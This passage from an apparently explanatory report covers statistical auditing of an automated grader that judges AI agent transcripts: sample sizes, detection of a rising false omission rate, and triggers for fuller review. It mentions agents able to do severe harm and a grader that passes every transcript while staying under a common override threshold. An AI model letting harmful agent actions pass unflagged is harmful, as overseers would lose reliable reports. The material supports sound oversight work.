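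If the developer accepted all ten and nothing relevant had changed, reviewers could read 100 passes from each later batch, which takes 17 hours instead of 105. They would also read every pass in which the agent had been able to do severe harm, or use software to check for the harm directly. A sample of 100 has a better than 99% chance of exposing a grader whose false omission rate has risen to 5%. But a sample of that size with no errors can only support an upper bound of 3%, so any claim of 1% for a later batch would depend on the earlier evidence.

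The developer also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a return to the larger sample. Any change in the table above should do so, as should a severe miss or a rejected batch. A general disagreement threshold is much less useful. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a formal review when people override more than 15% of a judge's verdicts, but in the running example, even a grader that passed every transcript would stay well below that threshold.
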